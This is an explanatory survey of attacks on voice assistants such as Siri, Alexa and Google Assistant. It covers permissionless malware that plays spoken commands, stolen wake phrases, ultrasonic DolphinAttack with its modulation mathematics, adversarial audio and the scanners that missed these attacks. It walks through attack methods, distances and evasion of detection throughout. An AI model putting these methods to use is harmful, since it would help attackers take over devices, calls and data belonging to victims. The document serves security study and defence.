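# Attacks on voice assistants that combine malware with hidden audio, and how hard they are to detect

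## How a voice assistant turns sound into action, and where it can be attacked

A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or one of Google's assistants, is software that carries out spoken requests. Voice assistants run on phones, on smart speakers and in cars. The assistant records sound through a microphone, works out what the speaker wants, and acts on it, for example by reading out a forecast, placing a call or locking a door. Most assistants have only weak ways of checking who or what made the sound. Since 2014, security researchers have shown that a malicious app can issue commands to the assistant on the same phone, that commands can reach a microphone at frequencies people can't hear, and that a command can be hidden inside audio that sounds harmless. They have mostly studied these methods separately, but an attacker could use malicious software (malware) and hidden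 audio together, and the combination might escape defences that would stop either one alone.

An attacker's potential gain depends on what the assistant is allowed to do, and assistants in late 2026 are allowed to do a lot. Amazon (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of customers use the new version of Alexa, and the Echo Dot speaker it released in October connects directly to lights, locks and thermostats. In September, Apple began rolling out Siri AI, which is still in beta (Apple, 2026). It draws on a user's messages, emails and photos, responds to what is on screen, takes actions across apps, and can help split a bill and pay friends.

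Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini. Google Assistant was due to leave Android phones in September, according to Holt (2026), in *Google Assistant will vanish from Android phones and connected devices in September*. The cutoff for speakers and displays is 2 August 2027, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*. The home version of Gemini already runs, in early access, on every smart speaker Google sells under its own name, but Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, found that his JBL display stayed on Google Assistant after he had switched the rest of his household. Some homes will therefore have both assistants for a while, so attacks on Google Assistant are still relevant.

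### From the air to the action

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides a voice assistant into three subsystems: voice capture, speech recognition and command execution. After someone wakes a smart speaker, a command such as "open the door" passes through them in that order.

Phones and other small devices mostly use a microphone built on a chip, in which a thin membrane sits next to a fixed plate full of holes. Changes in air pressure from a sound pass through the holes and flex the membrane. The membrane and plate form a capacitor with a nearly constant charge, so this movement produces a varying electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and a low-pass filter then removes frequencies above roughly 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. A digital converter then measures the signal, typically 44,100 times a second, and records each measurement as a number.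 At that rate, the recording can represent frequencies only up to about 22 kHz.

Each of these parts rests on an assumption. A microphone registers pressure and cannot distinguish a mouth from a loudspeaker, so the system is built on the assumption that a person is speaking. The designers also assumed that the microphone and amplifier would add no new frequencies, so the filter would remove anything inaudible. But Zhang and colleagues showed that distortion in the hardware can turn an ultrasonic signal back into ordinary speech before the filter acts. The later software is built on the assumption that the numbers it receives came from the converter.

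On a phone, that last assumption depends on the operating system, which uses app permissions to control which programs may use the microphone. An app permission lets an app use a protected resource, such as the microphone or the contact list, and often requires the user's approval. An Android app needed the user's permission to record sound but no permission to play it through the phone's speaker. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities of Voice Controlled Systems* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2018) singles out this gap because an assistant on the same phone can pick up what the app plays. The assistant usually has far wider permissions than the app.

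The digitised sound then goes to the wake-word detector, which listens continuously for the phrase that makes the assistant start treating sound as a request, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Pressing a button often has the same effect. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues examined, an Amazon Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone who said it clearly and loudly enough, while Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the person who had trained it. To check the speaker, the software extracts characteristic features of the voice, compares them with a stored model of the owner's voice and accepts the speaker if the similarity passes a threshold. A good recording of the owner may also pass this check.

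The detector thus treats the wake word as proof that somebody means to address the device, and sometimes as proof of who is speaking, but it is poor evidence of either. *Security and privacy problems in voice assistant applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Siri waking when people nearby said "Are you serious?" or "a series of". Once awake, the 2017 systems typically accepted a command from any voice, so even where they checked the speaker's identity, they checked it only on the two-word wake phrase and not on a command such as "open the door". A practical reason for these loose checks is that families share the devices, and *Protecting Voice Controlled Systems Using Sound Source Identification Based on Acoustic Cues* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2018) points out that restricting an assistant to particular users makes it less useful.

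The speech recogniser, a model that often runs on the company's servers, then turns the recorded sound into text. It cuts the signal into short overlapping frames and summarises each one as a set of features, which describe how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies. From the sequence of features, it estimates the most probable words. This relies on the assumption that a sound with the features of "open the door" would also sound like "open the door" to a listener, but nothing in the method guarantees that.

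Some newer systems replace the recogniser with an audio language model, which takes sound as input directly. The model may also be able to use tools, which are other programs it can call to send a message or operate a device. Such a system can act without first producing a transcript. It must also distinguish its user's requests from sounds it should not treat as instructions, such as a voice on the television or in a recording it has been asked to summarise.

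At the execution step, the assistant matches the request to an operation, in this case sending a signal to the lock. For most requests, the system carries out the operation without checking whether the earlier stages were correct, but unlocking often requires a further check. Consumer Reports describes an Alexa feature for unlocking doors that is off by default and requires a spoken PIN each time. After three wrong PINs, Alexa disables the feature. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* also requires developers to ask for a PIN or a one-time password before a voice request unlocks a car. "Open the door", the standard example in the research literature, is therefore in practice one of the better guarded commands. Turning off the lights, or placing a call that lets a stranger listen to the room, better represents what a voice command can do without a PIN. Because the PIN is spoken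 into the same microphone as the command, an attacker who has recorded it can play it back.

The last step is the spoken reply, which tells the owner that the door is open. This alerts an owner who did not ask for that, but only if they are within earshot. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could make exposure less likely by having the assistant lower its volume and dim its screen. The reply also requires a loudspeaker, which sits a few centimetres from the microphone. This makes self-issued commands possible, where a device plays a command through its own speaker and then obeys it.

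### Gong and Poellabauer's four points of attack

By early 2018, researchers in fields as different as operating systems, signal processing and machine learning had published about a dozen attacks. Gong and Poellabauer sorted them by where each one enters the pipeline.

The simplest attack is the replay attack, in which the attacker plays a recorded voice to make the system perform some action. It takes little skill, but anyone in the room can hear it, and Gong and Poellabauer regard it as a limited threat by itself.

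In an operating-system-level attack, software on the device triggers the assistant or feeds it sound. The survey covers three examples, all on Android. In one, GVS-Attack, malware that needs no permissions monitors the phone's surroundings until nobody seems to be around, then plays a command aloud. The attacker does not have to be nearby. According to the survey, malware with high permissions could also pass an audio file into the microphone's data path without playing it, a silent method called direct injection.

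Hardware-level attacks send a signal that the device's circuitry converts into speech. DolphinAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, uses ultrasound and works from up to 175 cm away. Another attack uses radio waves, which the cable of a plugged-in headset picks up like an antenna. People cannot hear either signal, but the attacker needs special equipment within range, and people may notice the transmitter.

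Finally, machine-learning-level attacks use adversarial audio, which is sound altered by optimisation so that a model transcribes something different from what a listener hears. In the survey's example, a person hears "hello" and the recogniser outputs "open the door". The most precise method available at the time changed a recording by less than 0.1 per cent and made DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, transcribe it as any text the attacker chose.

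The survey also compares how much attackers need to know about their target. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target's design and internal details, while a black-box attack assumes none. Gong and Poellabauer class the operating-system attacks as white-box and the hardware attacks as usually white-box, because anyone can read Android's source code or take a phone apart. Practical attacks on speech recognisers tend to be black-box, because companies keep their models secret and run them on their own servers. This secrecy offers only limited protection, because different recognisers rely on similar features and a sound that fools one sometimes fools another.

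Gong and Poellabauer's survey seems to go too far when it infers that the Echo's closed operating system prevents attacks on it. Outsiders can't read the code, but they can still buy the device and experiment on it, which is how Zhang and colleagues assume their own attacker would learn about a target.

The four classes also overlap. In their later paper, Gong and Poellabauer add a fifth, impersonation, in which someone other than the owner talks to the device. They then observe that all the others are variants of replay, because an electronic device produces the signal instead of a person. A system that could reliably tell a live speaker from a machine, a task known as liveness detection, might therefore reject several kinds of attack at once, including ones not yet invented. Direct injection fits this scheme badly, though, because there is no sound source in the room to examine.

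### The proposal to combine them

Gong and Poellabauer end their comparison by remarking that attacks can be combined "to become even more dangerous". Their example joins GVS-Attack to the 0.1 per cent method. The malware would still wait for its opportunity, but would then play adversarial audio that sounds like normal speech instead of a plain spoken command. This would be a chained attack, in which each stage strikes a different part of the assistant's pipeline and enables or hides another stage. Gong and Poellabauer only proposed this combination; they did not build the malware, test any device or give a success rate.

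GVS-Attack has to wait for an empty room because people can hear and understand its commands. Disguising a command as small talk would make the timing less critical, and using malware would avoid the need to get a loudspeaker close to the victim's phone. However, the disguise fools only human listeners. The app is still on the phone, and the operating system could detect that it plays a sound just before the assistant wakes.

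The survey's evidence makes it doubtful that the pairing could have worked in 2018. The 0.1 per cent method failed when played over the air, which a command must cross to get from a phone's speaker to its microphone. The method was also white-box, meaning that it required knowledge of the recogniser's internals, and commercial assistants used undisclosed recognisers. Three other attacks in the survey fooled unknown recognisers, but two produced conspicuous garbled noise and the third only made recognition fail, without substituting a command of the attacker's choice. The proposal requires audio that sounds normal, carries a chosen command and works on an unknown system, and no attack in the survey met all three requirements. The audio would also have to trigger the wake-word detector.

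Direct injection would remove the first obstacle, since the altered recording would arrive intact. But nobody would hear the command, so there would be little reason to disguise it. Adversarial audio is most useful to malware when the command is played aloud, which is also when it is hardest to deliver intact.

Gong and Poellabauer suggest a further combination that has received less attention. Any of the attacks could be joined to a third Android attack, which conducts a dialogue with the assistant to carry out actions that take more than one step. These include commands guarded by a request for a PIN or confirmation, which a single hidden phrase cannot complete.

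The hidden sound can also come first and the malware second. Zhang and colleagues list several harms from inaudible commands, including an instruction to open a malicious website, which can then attack the device through a flaw in its software. The attacker then needs no foothold on the phone at the start.

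## What malicious software on the device can do

Malware that gives orders to a voice assistant exploits a weakness known as the confused deputy, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term in an account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler that kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write debugging output to it. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

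Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters": it had authority from both its licence and the customer who ran it, but no way to specify which it was using. He adds that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when they gave the compiler the licence.

A voice assistant on a phone has permission to place calls, read messages and look up the owner's location, and it uses those permissions for almost any request that reaches the microphone. An app that may not place calls can therefore play a spoken request for the assistant to place one. "The Confused Deputy", a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes a similar problem at Tymshare, where a customer could make a compiler overwrite a billing file that the customer had no permission to change. The assistant is more vulnerable than the compiler, because the customer at least had to run the compiler openly. Hardy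 proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry the authority to use it, so that customers could pass on only the authority they had. A spoken request can't carry authority in this way, so the assistant has to infer it from the voice or the circumstances.

The same pattern occurs between apps without any sound. Pan, Ge and Sun (2025) examined ten Android assistants in *A First Look at Privacy Risks of Android Task-executable Voice Assistant Applications*. One, Ultimate Alexa Voice Assistant, does not declare permission to place calls or read contacts. When a user asks it to call someone, it passes the request through a cloud service to a companion app, Phone Link, which has those permissions and dials. Pan and colleagues describe this as a route that attackers could exploit, though their example is fairly benign, since both apps appear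 to come from the same developer and Phone Link checks that it has the permissions before it dials. Still, someone reading the first app's permissions would not learn that talking to it can start a phone call.

### GVS-Attack: an app with no permissions

Diao, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Your Voice Assistant is Mine*, built an Android app that needed no permissions and used Google Voice Search, a forerunner of Google Assistant, to act on its behalf. The app, VoicEmployer, could pose as any ordinary program, and the owner had to open it only once. VoicEmployer opened Voice Search with an intent, a message that one Android app can send to open another. It then played a synthetic voice through the phone's speaker, giving the command to call a number. The microphone picked up the command, and Voice Search placed the call. The attack needed no wake word because the intent had opened the assistant.

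Android supervises the messages between apps, but it could not control sound travelling from the speaker to the microphone. Its checks could establish only that one app had opened a Google program and played a sound, and that the Google program had then made a call. Android allowed all of these actions.

The simplest version of the attack dialled a number of the attacker's choice, such as a premium-rate line, even when the owner had locked the phone with a password. Voice Search normally refused requests on a locked phone but allowed calls through a Bluetooth headset. Google's app did not properly check that a headset was connected, so any app could use this exception. Voice Search asked for confirmation before dialling, and VoicEmployer answered with a recorded "OK". Diao and colleagues reported the flaw to Google in May 2014.

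On a phone without a password or pattern lock, VoicEmployer could use the assistant's full range of commands. More than 30 per cent of users had no such lock, according to surveys that Diao and colleagues cite. They list twelve requests and the permissions an app would have needed to do the same things itself. To send a text message, for example, an app needed permission to read contacts and to write and send messages. VoicEmployer could ask "What is my next meeting?" instead of getting permission to read the calendar, and ask the distance to a landmark instead of getting permission to read the phone's precise location. It could not complete some requests because the owner had to touch the screen.

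In the most elaborate version of the attack, the malicious app first phoned the attacker. The attacker then spoke commands through the victim's phone, Voice Search carried them out, and the attacker heard the replies over the call. This meant that an app without internet permission could still leak information. An attacker could also locate the owner by asking how far away one landmark after another was, until one was only metres away.

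VoicEmployer worked on all three phones that Diao and colleagues tried, a Samsung Galaxy S3, a Meizu MX2 and a Motorola A953. They report that the assistant carried out nearly 100 per cent of the commands, but they don't say how many they tried. The conditions were favourable, with quiet surroundings, commands in simple English and a voice synthesised by Google's own software. When the team repeated the test on the subway and in a canteen, background noise, especially other people's voices, made recognition less accurate.

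VoicEmployer's attack worked best in a quiet place where the owner was asleep or absent. The malware checked for these conditions using the light sensor, motion sensor, clock and screen state, none of which required a permission. The paper's typical scenario is a bedroom at three in the morning. Diao and colleagues argue that the owner would sleep through the command, because noise usually wakes people only above about 55 decibels. Their measurements only partly support this, since the peaks were 53 to 54 decibels two metres from the phone but 57 to 58 at half a metre, and a phone on a bedside table may be that close to the sleeper's head. The assistant's spoken reply could also wake the owner.

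Alepis and Patsakis returned to the problem in 2017 with *Monkey says, monkey does*, the source of the dialogue attack in Gong and Poellabauer's survey. In *Normal Permissions in Android*, a conference talk from the same year, Patsakis and Alepis (2017) assume an app that has only "normal" permissions, which Android grants at installation without asking the user. Such an app could still open the assistant and speak to it with the phone's speech synthesiser. Their examples include sending the owner's location to a contact and opening the camera, then saying "Shoot". They urge special caution about the request to read the last text message, presumably because many services send login codes by text. The app could also collect the owner's words as text without microphone permission, by repeatedly opening Android's speech-to-text feature.

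The voice assistant also seems to have gained permissions that malware could use through it. Diao and colleagues counted 38 permissions for the Google Search app in 2014, and Patsakis and Alepis later counted 84 for Google Assistant, although the two teams may have counted differently. Newer versions of Android restrict what apps can do from the background, so neither team's results carry over directly to current phones.

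### Stealing the wake phrase

Malware can open an assistant with an intent only if the assistant accepts intents. It can play the wake word instead, but many phones respond to it only in the owner's voice, so the malware has to record the owner first.

Jang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *A11y Attacks*, a wider study of accessibility features for people with disabilities, replayed an owner's recorded voice to wake the assistant on a Moto X phone. The phone's Touchless Control feature checked that the phrase "OK Google Now" came from the owner. A test app recorded sound in the background, the researchers cut the phrase out of the recording by hand, and the app played it back through the speaker. The assistant woke and then accepted commands in a synthetic voice. Owners say the phrase often, so a recording would be easy to obtain, but the researchers did not automate finding the phrase in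 it.

The same study found twelve attacks on four operating systems, most of which did not involve speech. One that did, on Windows 8.1, had more serious consequences than the attack on the phone. Windows stopped ordinary programs from sending clicks or keystrokes to programs with administrator rights, but Windows Speech Recognition always ran with those rights and accepted sound from the computer's own speakers. The researchers' malware opened a system tool that it could not control directly, then played synthetic speech that made Speech Recognition open an administrator command prompt from the tool's menu. Further spoken commands restarted the malware with administrator rights of its own, whereas VoicEmployer could only use the assistant's authority for one request at a time.

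In *Using AI to Hack IA*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one behind DolphinAttack, automated the theft of the wake phrase on Android phones. They disguised their spyware as RocketGo, a game in which the player makes a rocket rise by blowing or screaming into the phone. RocketGo requested permission to record audio, use the internet and read the phone's state, which shows when a call begins. The gameplay gave it a plausible reason to use the microphone, and the other two permissions were common. The ten most popular games on Google Play all asked for internet access, and five asked for the phone's state.

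When the owner was on a call, RocketGo recorded the owner's speech and searched it for the words of the wake phrase. In experiments, a phrase assembled from whole words woke the assistant every time, and one assembled from syllables of other words worked about 40 per cent of the time. The assistant no longer checked the voice once it was awake, so RocketGo fetched commands from a server as text and had the phone's speech synthesiser read them out.

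Zhang, Wen and colleagues justify this longer route by saying that the intent method works only on Google's assistant. But Diao and colleagues found that on a Galaxy S3 with Samsung's official software, the intent opened Samsung's assistant, S Voice. A recording of the owner is still more general, because it works on any assistant that wakes to a voice.

### How RocketGo chose its moment

VoicEmployer needed the owner to be asleep or elsewhere, but RocketGo was designed for a phone in the owner's pocket or hand and relied on background noise to cover the command. Zhang, Wen and colleagues tested when this would work by having ten volunteers carry phones in six everyday situations. The phone played a wake phrase and a command at a random moment, and the attempt counted as a failure if the volunteer noticed, even if the assistant carried out the command.

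The results depended almost entirely on the surroundings. On a quiet road and in a car, volunteers noticed all 20 attempts. Along a highway, on public transport and in a restaurant, they noticed none, and between 17 and 19 of the 20 attempts succeeded. The volunteers knew the purpose of the experiment, so they were probably more alert than an ordinary owner.

The team used these recordings to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It used readings from the microphone, light sensor and motion sensor to predict whether an attack would succeed. RocketGo then ran the classifier in five settings over a day, automatically determining every three minutes whether to attack.

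| Setting | Attacks launched | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting on a bus | 20 | 19 |
| Walking at a university | 2 | 2 |
| Lunch in a restaurant | 18 | 18 |
| Sitting in a classroom | 0 | – |
| Shopping in a supermarket | 12 | 10 |

The restaurant figures come from the paper's table, but the figure in its text is 19 out of 19. According to the table, 49 of 52 attacks succeeded. The one failure on the bus happened when the noise suddenly dropped during the command and the volunteer heard it. Two attacks failed in the supermarket, one because a volunteer noticed it and the other because the assistant did not recognise the command.

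This high success rate covers only the moments that RocketGo selected. It never attacked in the classroom, which was too quiet. An owner who drives to a quiet office and back would give it few opportunities. The experiment also measured only whether people noticed the sound, not whether the owner would later find the entry that a call or message leaves in the phone's records.

The sensors also use power. Zhang, Wen and colleagues measured about 0.8 milliampere-hours per minute while RocketGo monitored its surroundings, which they call negligible compared with 6.1 for video playback. But the monitoring can run much longer than a video. Over 16 hours, it would use about 770 milliampere-hours, roughly a quarter of the 3,000 milliampere-hour battery in the Galaxy S9 they tested. They found ways to lower the rate, to 0.4 per minute at best, but acknowledge that a long wait for the right moment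 might still draw the owner's attention.

### What the malware scanners reported

Neither VoicEmployer nor RocketGo set off any malware scanner that its creators tried. In 2014, Diao and colleagues tested VoicEmployer against Android security apps from AVG, McAfee, Avira, ESET and Norton. None flagged it in a scan, and none of their real-time monitors reacted during the attack.

In 2018, Zhang, Wen and colleagues ran a broader set of tests. They submitted RocketGo to VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, and tried it against the ten most popular antivirus apps on Google Play. None reported it as malicious. RocketGo also passed Bouncer, the system Google used to test apps submitted to its store, and the team withdrew the app immediately afterwards. They also trained Drebin, an academic machine-learning malware classifier, on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless apps,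 and it labelled RocketGo harmless.

Both teams attribute these results to the confused deputy problem. A trusted assistant performed the harmful acts, such as sending a message, and the scanners did not treat its actions as suspicious. VoicEmployer had no permissions for a scanner to flag. Diao and colleagues also argue, but did not test, that their attack would defeat tools such as TaintDroid, which label sensitive data and track it through a phone's software, because the command leaves the software as sound.

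The explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't show how much the assistant contributed. Both programs were new, and Zhang, Wen and colleagues say that commercial scanners of the time looked for known signatures and sensitive operations. Such scanners may miss any new program. Neither team reports testing an equally new app that sent the messages itself, which they would have needed to separate the assistant's effect from that of the program being new.

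Drebin's result is somewhat stronger evidence, because a trained classifier is meant to recognise unfamiliar malware, but it covers only one app. Bouncer's result is weaker evidence. Bouncer ran apps in a test environment, and RocketGo played a command only after recording a phone call and detecting noisy surroundings, so the test may never have reached that stage. All these scanners have also changed since then.

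### The speaker and the microphone

In both GVS-Attack and the Moto X attack, the malware plays the command through the device's speaker, and the assistant hears it through the microphone. Surveys often wrongly describe the malware as using the microphone to issue its commands. Gong and Poellabauer write in their table of attacks that GVS-Attack replays a voice "using built-in microphone", although they correctly name the speaker in their text. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, similarly say that the Moto X malware replayed the wake phrase through the device's microphone.

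On the Android phones of 2014, malware that kept the microphone in use would have stopped the voice assistant from hearing the attacker's commands. Diao and colleagues explain that only one app at a time could record through Android's standard programming interface. Phone calls were an exception because the hardware handled their audio separately, so Voice Search could still listen while the attacker was on the line.

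Some of the malware uses the microphone to prepare for the attack. The Moto X app used it to record the wake phrase, and RocketGo used it to record the wake phrase and measure background noise. Denying RocketGo microphone access would have prevented both, but it would not have helped against VoicEmployer, which never asked for the microphone. VoicEmployer used self-issued commands, meaning that the device obeyed its own audio output. Researchers later did the same with smart speakers in an attack named Alexa versus Alexa.

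### Direct injection

Playing a command aloud always risks revealing the attack. Direct injection, the silent method that Gong and Poellabauer thought possible for malware with high permissions, would remove that risk. They credit the idea to Diao and colleagues, who were much less optimistic about it in their 2014 paper's passage on a "soundless attack".

Diao and colleagues give two reasons why an ordinary Android app could not present an audio file to the assistant as microphone input. First, the app could not use the microphone at the same time as the assistant. Second, the phone would need support from its kernel (the core of the operating system) or its drivers (the software that operates the hardware). An Android app can't alter the kernel or install drivers, and no permission a user can ordinarily grant changes that. Windows and Linux users can install a driver that creates a virtual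 microphone, and one such product, VB-Audio Virtual Cable, was already available.

The attacker would therefore have to control the phone at a deeper level. Diao and colleagues consider it feasible to do this with a customised version of Android that has modified audio drivers, but somebody would have to install it on the victim's phone. Other researchers had found that some manufacturers, when adapting Android for their phones, left important hardware interfaces open to any app. A similar mistake in the audio drivers might let an app write to them, but Diao and colleagues found no such opening on their test phones. They also looked at the network connection, since Voice Search sent its recordings to Google for recognition, but the connection was encrypted and they could not work out how the software compressed the audio.

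An attacker who has replaced the phone's drivers can probably read its messages and track its location without using the assistant. Direct injection would help such an attacker most when the assistant controls something outside the phone, such as a door lock or a payment account. Injection is easier on a desktop computer because virtual microphones are ordinary products, although installing a driver usually requires an administrator's approval.

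Researchers have also injected audio without any software on the target. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes an attack on an office landline with equipment that fits in a suitcase. The attacker, 50 centimetres away on the other side of an office wall, uses electromagnetic signals to eavesdrop on a call, clones the speaker's voice and sends the cloned speech into the phone's audio output circuit, where the victim hears it through a headset. The attack deceives a person rather than an assistant and works on the phone's output side, but it shows that an attacker can insert speech into an audio circuit without first playing it aloud.

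Diao and colleagues also considered playing the command through the speaker at a frequency above human hearing, but rejected the idea because Voice Search filtered out sounds beyond the normal range of a voice. DolphinAttack got around this filtering three years later.

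## Commands carried at frequencies people cannot hear

An ultrasonic command is a spoken command shifted above the range of human hearing. Distortion in the microphone creates a copy of the command at normal speech frequencies. The filtering that led Diao and colleagues to dismiss such commands doesn't stop them, because it happens after this copy is made.

### How distortion recovers the speech

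An ideal microphone is linear, which means that its output contains only the frequencies in the sound that reached it. Real microphones and amplifiers are slightly nonlinear. If s(t) is the incoming sound, the output is roughly

k₁s(t) + k₂s(t)²

where k₁ is the ordinary amplification and k₂, normally much smaller, measures the distortion. Higher powers of s(t) also appear, but they are usually weak enough to ignore. The squared term matters most when the sound is strong.

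An attacker can exploit that term with amplitude modulation, the method used in AM radio. The attacker takes a steady tone at an inaudible frequency f_c, known as the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the waveform of the speech, m(t):

s(t) = [1 + m(t)]cos(2πf_c t)

All the energy in this signal lies close to f_c, so nobody hears it. The square of a cosine equals half of one plus the cosine of twice the angle, so squaring the signal gives

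s(t)² = ½[1 + m(t)]² + ½[1 + m(t)]²cos(4πf_c t)

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency, and the low-pass filter removes it. The filter also removes k₁s(t), which is still ultrasonic. This leaves

(k₂/2)[1 + m(t)]² = k₂/2 + k₂m(t) + (k₂/2)m(t)²

The first term is a constant, which makes no sound. The second is the original speech, scaled by k₂. The third is a distorted by-product of the speech, which some detectors look for. The attack depends on the steady carrier, represented by the "1" in the transmitted signal, because without it squaring would leave only the by-product.

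Suppose the "speech" is a single 1 kHz tone and the carrier is at 25 kHz. Modulation adds a weaker tone on each side of the carrier, so the sound in the air consists of tones at 24, 25 and 26 kHz. Squaring this mixture produces tones at the sums and differences of those frequencies. The sums lie between 48 and 52 kHz, and the filter removes them. The carrier differs from each of its neighbours by 1 kHz, which restores the original tone. The two neighbours differ from each other by 2 kHz, which produces the by-product. At full modulation depth, the 2 kHz tone has a quarter of the amplitude of the 1 kHz tone.

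Real speech contains many frequencies, so its by-product is more complicated. In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) examined the by-product of the command "Alexa, mute yourself". It was relatively weak and mostly overlapped the speech, with some energy below 50 Hz, so the command remained recognisable.

Zhang and colleagues checked the recovered speech in DolphinAttack by comparing recordings of a synthetic "Hey" with the original. They measured distortion with a score, and speech recognisers usually accept anything below 8. The word scored 3.1 when they played it aloud and 7.6, just within the usual limit, when they sent it by ultrasound.

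The same effect has other uses. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer* (2019) describes commercial devices, priced from $799 to $6,900, that use ultrasound to stop nearby microphones from recording. *SUAD* (2025) proposes using ultrasound to block ultrasonic commands.

Diao and colleagues overlooked the distortion, but their conclusion was nearly correct for the malware they had in mind, which could use only the phone's own speaker. According to Zhang and colleagues, most phones in 2017 could not produce frequencies above 24 kHz, which leaves too little room for a whole modulated voice above the range of hearing. They found one phone that could go higher, a Samsung Galaxy S6 edge. Its speaker was weak at those frequencies, but the phone controlled an Apple Watch from 2 cm away. Later attacks used near-ultrasound, which ordinary speakers can play.

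### What the first experiments achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana. The devices included phones, laptops, an Amazon Echo and an Audi Q3. Most tests took place in a laboratory with moderate background noise, and the device's microphone faced a specialised ultrasonic speaker. The team tested separately whether a device would wake to an ultrasonic wake word and whether, once woken by hand, it would recognise every word of an ultrasonic command. The commands included telling phones to call a number and telling the Echo to open the back door.

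The paper states that all the devices interpreted the commands correctly, but its results table shows one exception, the iPhone 6 Plus, which woke to "Hey Siri" from 2 cm but did not recognise the command at all. The other devices had very different ranges, as this selection shows.

| Device | Maximum distance for a command | Maximum distance for the wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
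| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | – |
| iPhone 6s | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Failed | 2 cm |

The 175 cm limit usually quoted for DolphinAttack is its best result, on a phone that was already six years old. Half of the 16 models tested obeyed commands only from 30 cm or less, or did not obey them at all. The ultrasound was also very intense, at 125 decibels measured 10 cm from the speaker.

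An attacker who uses ultrasound must still pass any check on the speaker's voice. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried to wake it with 89 others, and 35 worked. That is a high failure rate for a security check, but a real owner's voice might be harder to match than a synthetic one. Later studies of ultrasonic commands generally assume that the attacker can clone the owner's voice.

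Song and Mittal (2017) independently developed a similar attack, described in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (a different paper from the one by Roy and colleagues with the same main title). They played each command 50 times in a closed meeting room. An Android phone 3 metres away turned on airplane mode every time, and an Amazon Echo 2 metres away added milk to a shopping list 40 times. Song and Mittal attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic covering its microphone.

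Song and Mittal made a Nexus 5X take a picture with a command sent from 2 metres away. Zhang and colleagues reached only 6 cm with the same model, though their command, to call a number, is harder to recognise. The transmitter may explain much of this difference, so neither distance is a fixed property of the phone. Loudness may also have contributed, because Roy and colleagues report that Song and Mittal's attack achieved its range by becoming partly audible.

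### Why an ultrasonic command need not be adversarial audio

Researchers often describe both ultrasonic commands and adversarial audio as "hidden" commands, but the two are hidden in different ways. An ultrasonic command is ordinary speech carried at a frequency too high for people to hear. If played back, the microphone's recording would sound like a slightly distorted voice saying "turn on airplane mode", and the speech recogniser transcribes those words correctly. With adversarial audio, people can hear the sound, but the recogniser transcribes a command that they do not hear in it.

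*MetaGuardian* (2025), a paper on defending voice assistants, treats adversarial and inaudible attacks as separate types. Its third type works from more than 100 metres away, using a laser that varies in brightness to make the microphone register a command. Like ultrasound, or the radio waves in Gong and Poellabauer's survey, the laser can carry an ordinary command.

In the DolphinAttack experiments, the hardware made much more difference than the speech recogniser. Zhang and colleagues sent an Apple Watch three commands in each of five languages, without tailoring them to the recogniser, and each command's average recognition rate was between 96 and 100 per cent. The iPhones in the study all ran Siri, but among those that accepted a command, the maximum distance ranged from 4 to 175 cm. The recogniser still had some effect. On the same iPhone SE, Siri accepted commands from 30 cm and voice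 search in Google's Chrome browser from 16 cm.

For an attacker using ultrasound, knowing about the target's microphone is therefore more important than knowing about its speech recogniser. Training the recogniser to resist adversarial audio would not solve the problem, because the recogniser transcribes these commands correctly. To block them, it would have to reject commands it can transcribe because the speech arrived as ultrasound.

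The distinction also matters for the combined attack that Gong and Poellabauer propose, in which malware plays a disguised command. If the phone's speaker could transmit ultrasound well enough, the malware wouldn't need to disguise the command, because nobody would hear it.

An attacker can also use both methods at once. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) put adversarial audio on an ultrasonic carrier, which people cannot hear, to change how a recogniser transcribed a user's speech.

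### Range and audibility

Playing an ultrasonic command louder extends its range. When Song and Mittal increased the power supplied to their speaker from 9.2 to 23.7 watts, the range to the phone grew from 2.2 to 3.5 metres. In their measurements, range grew roughly with the square root of power, so doubling the distance would take about four times the power.

But loudspeakers are also nonlinear, so at high power the speaker distorts the signal as the microphone does, and the command becomes audible before it reaches the target. Roy and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing the signal among 61 small speakers, so that no single speaker reproduced the command audibly. Half of their attempts to wake an Echo from 24 feet (7.3 metres) succeeded. They measured the sound that still leaked into the audible range at 5 to 10 decibels below the threshold of hearing.

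*The Feasibility of Injecting Inaudible Voice Commands to Voice Assistants* (2019) continued the DolphinAttack work. Ning, He and colleagues (2025) report in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* that the longer-range system reached an iPhone X from 19.8 metres. It used 40 speakers and bulky external equipment, which would be hard to hide in a public place.

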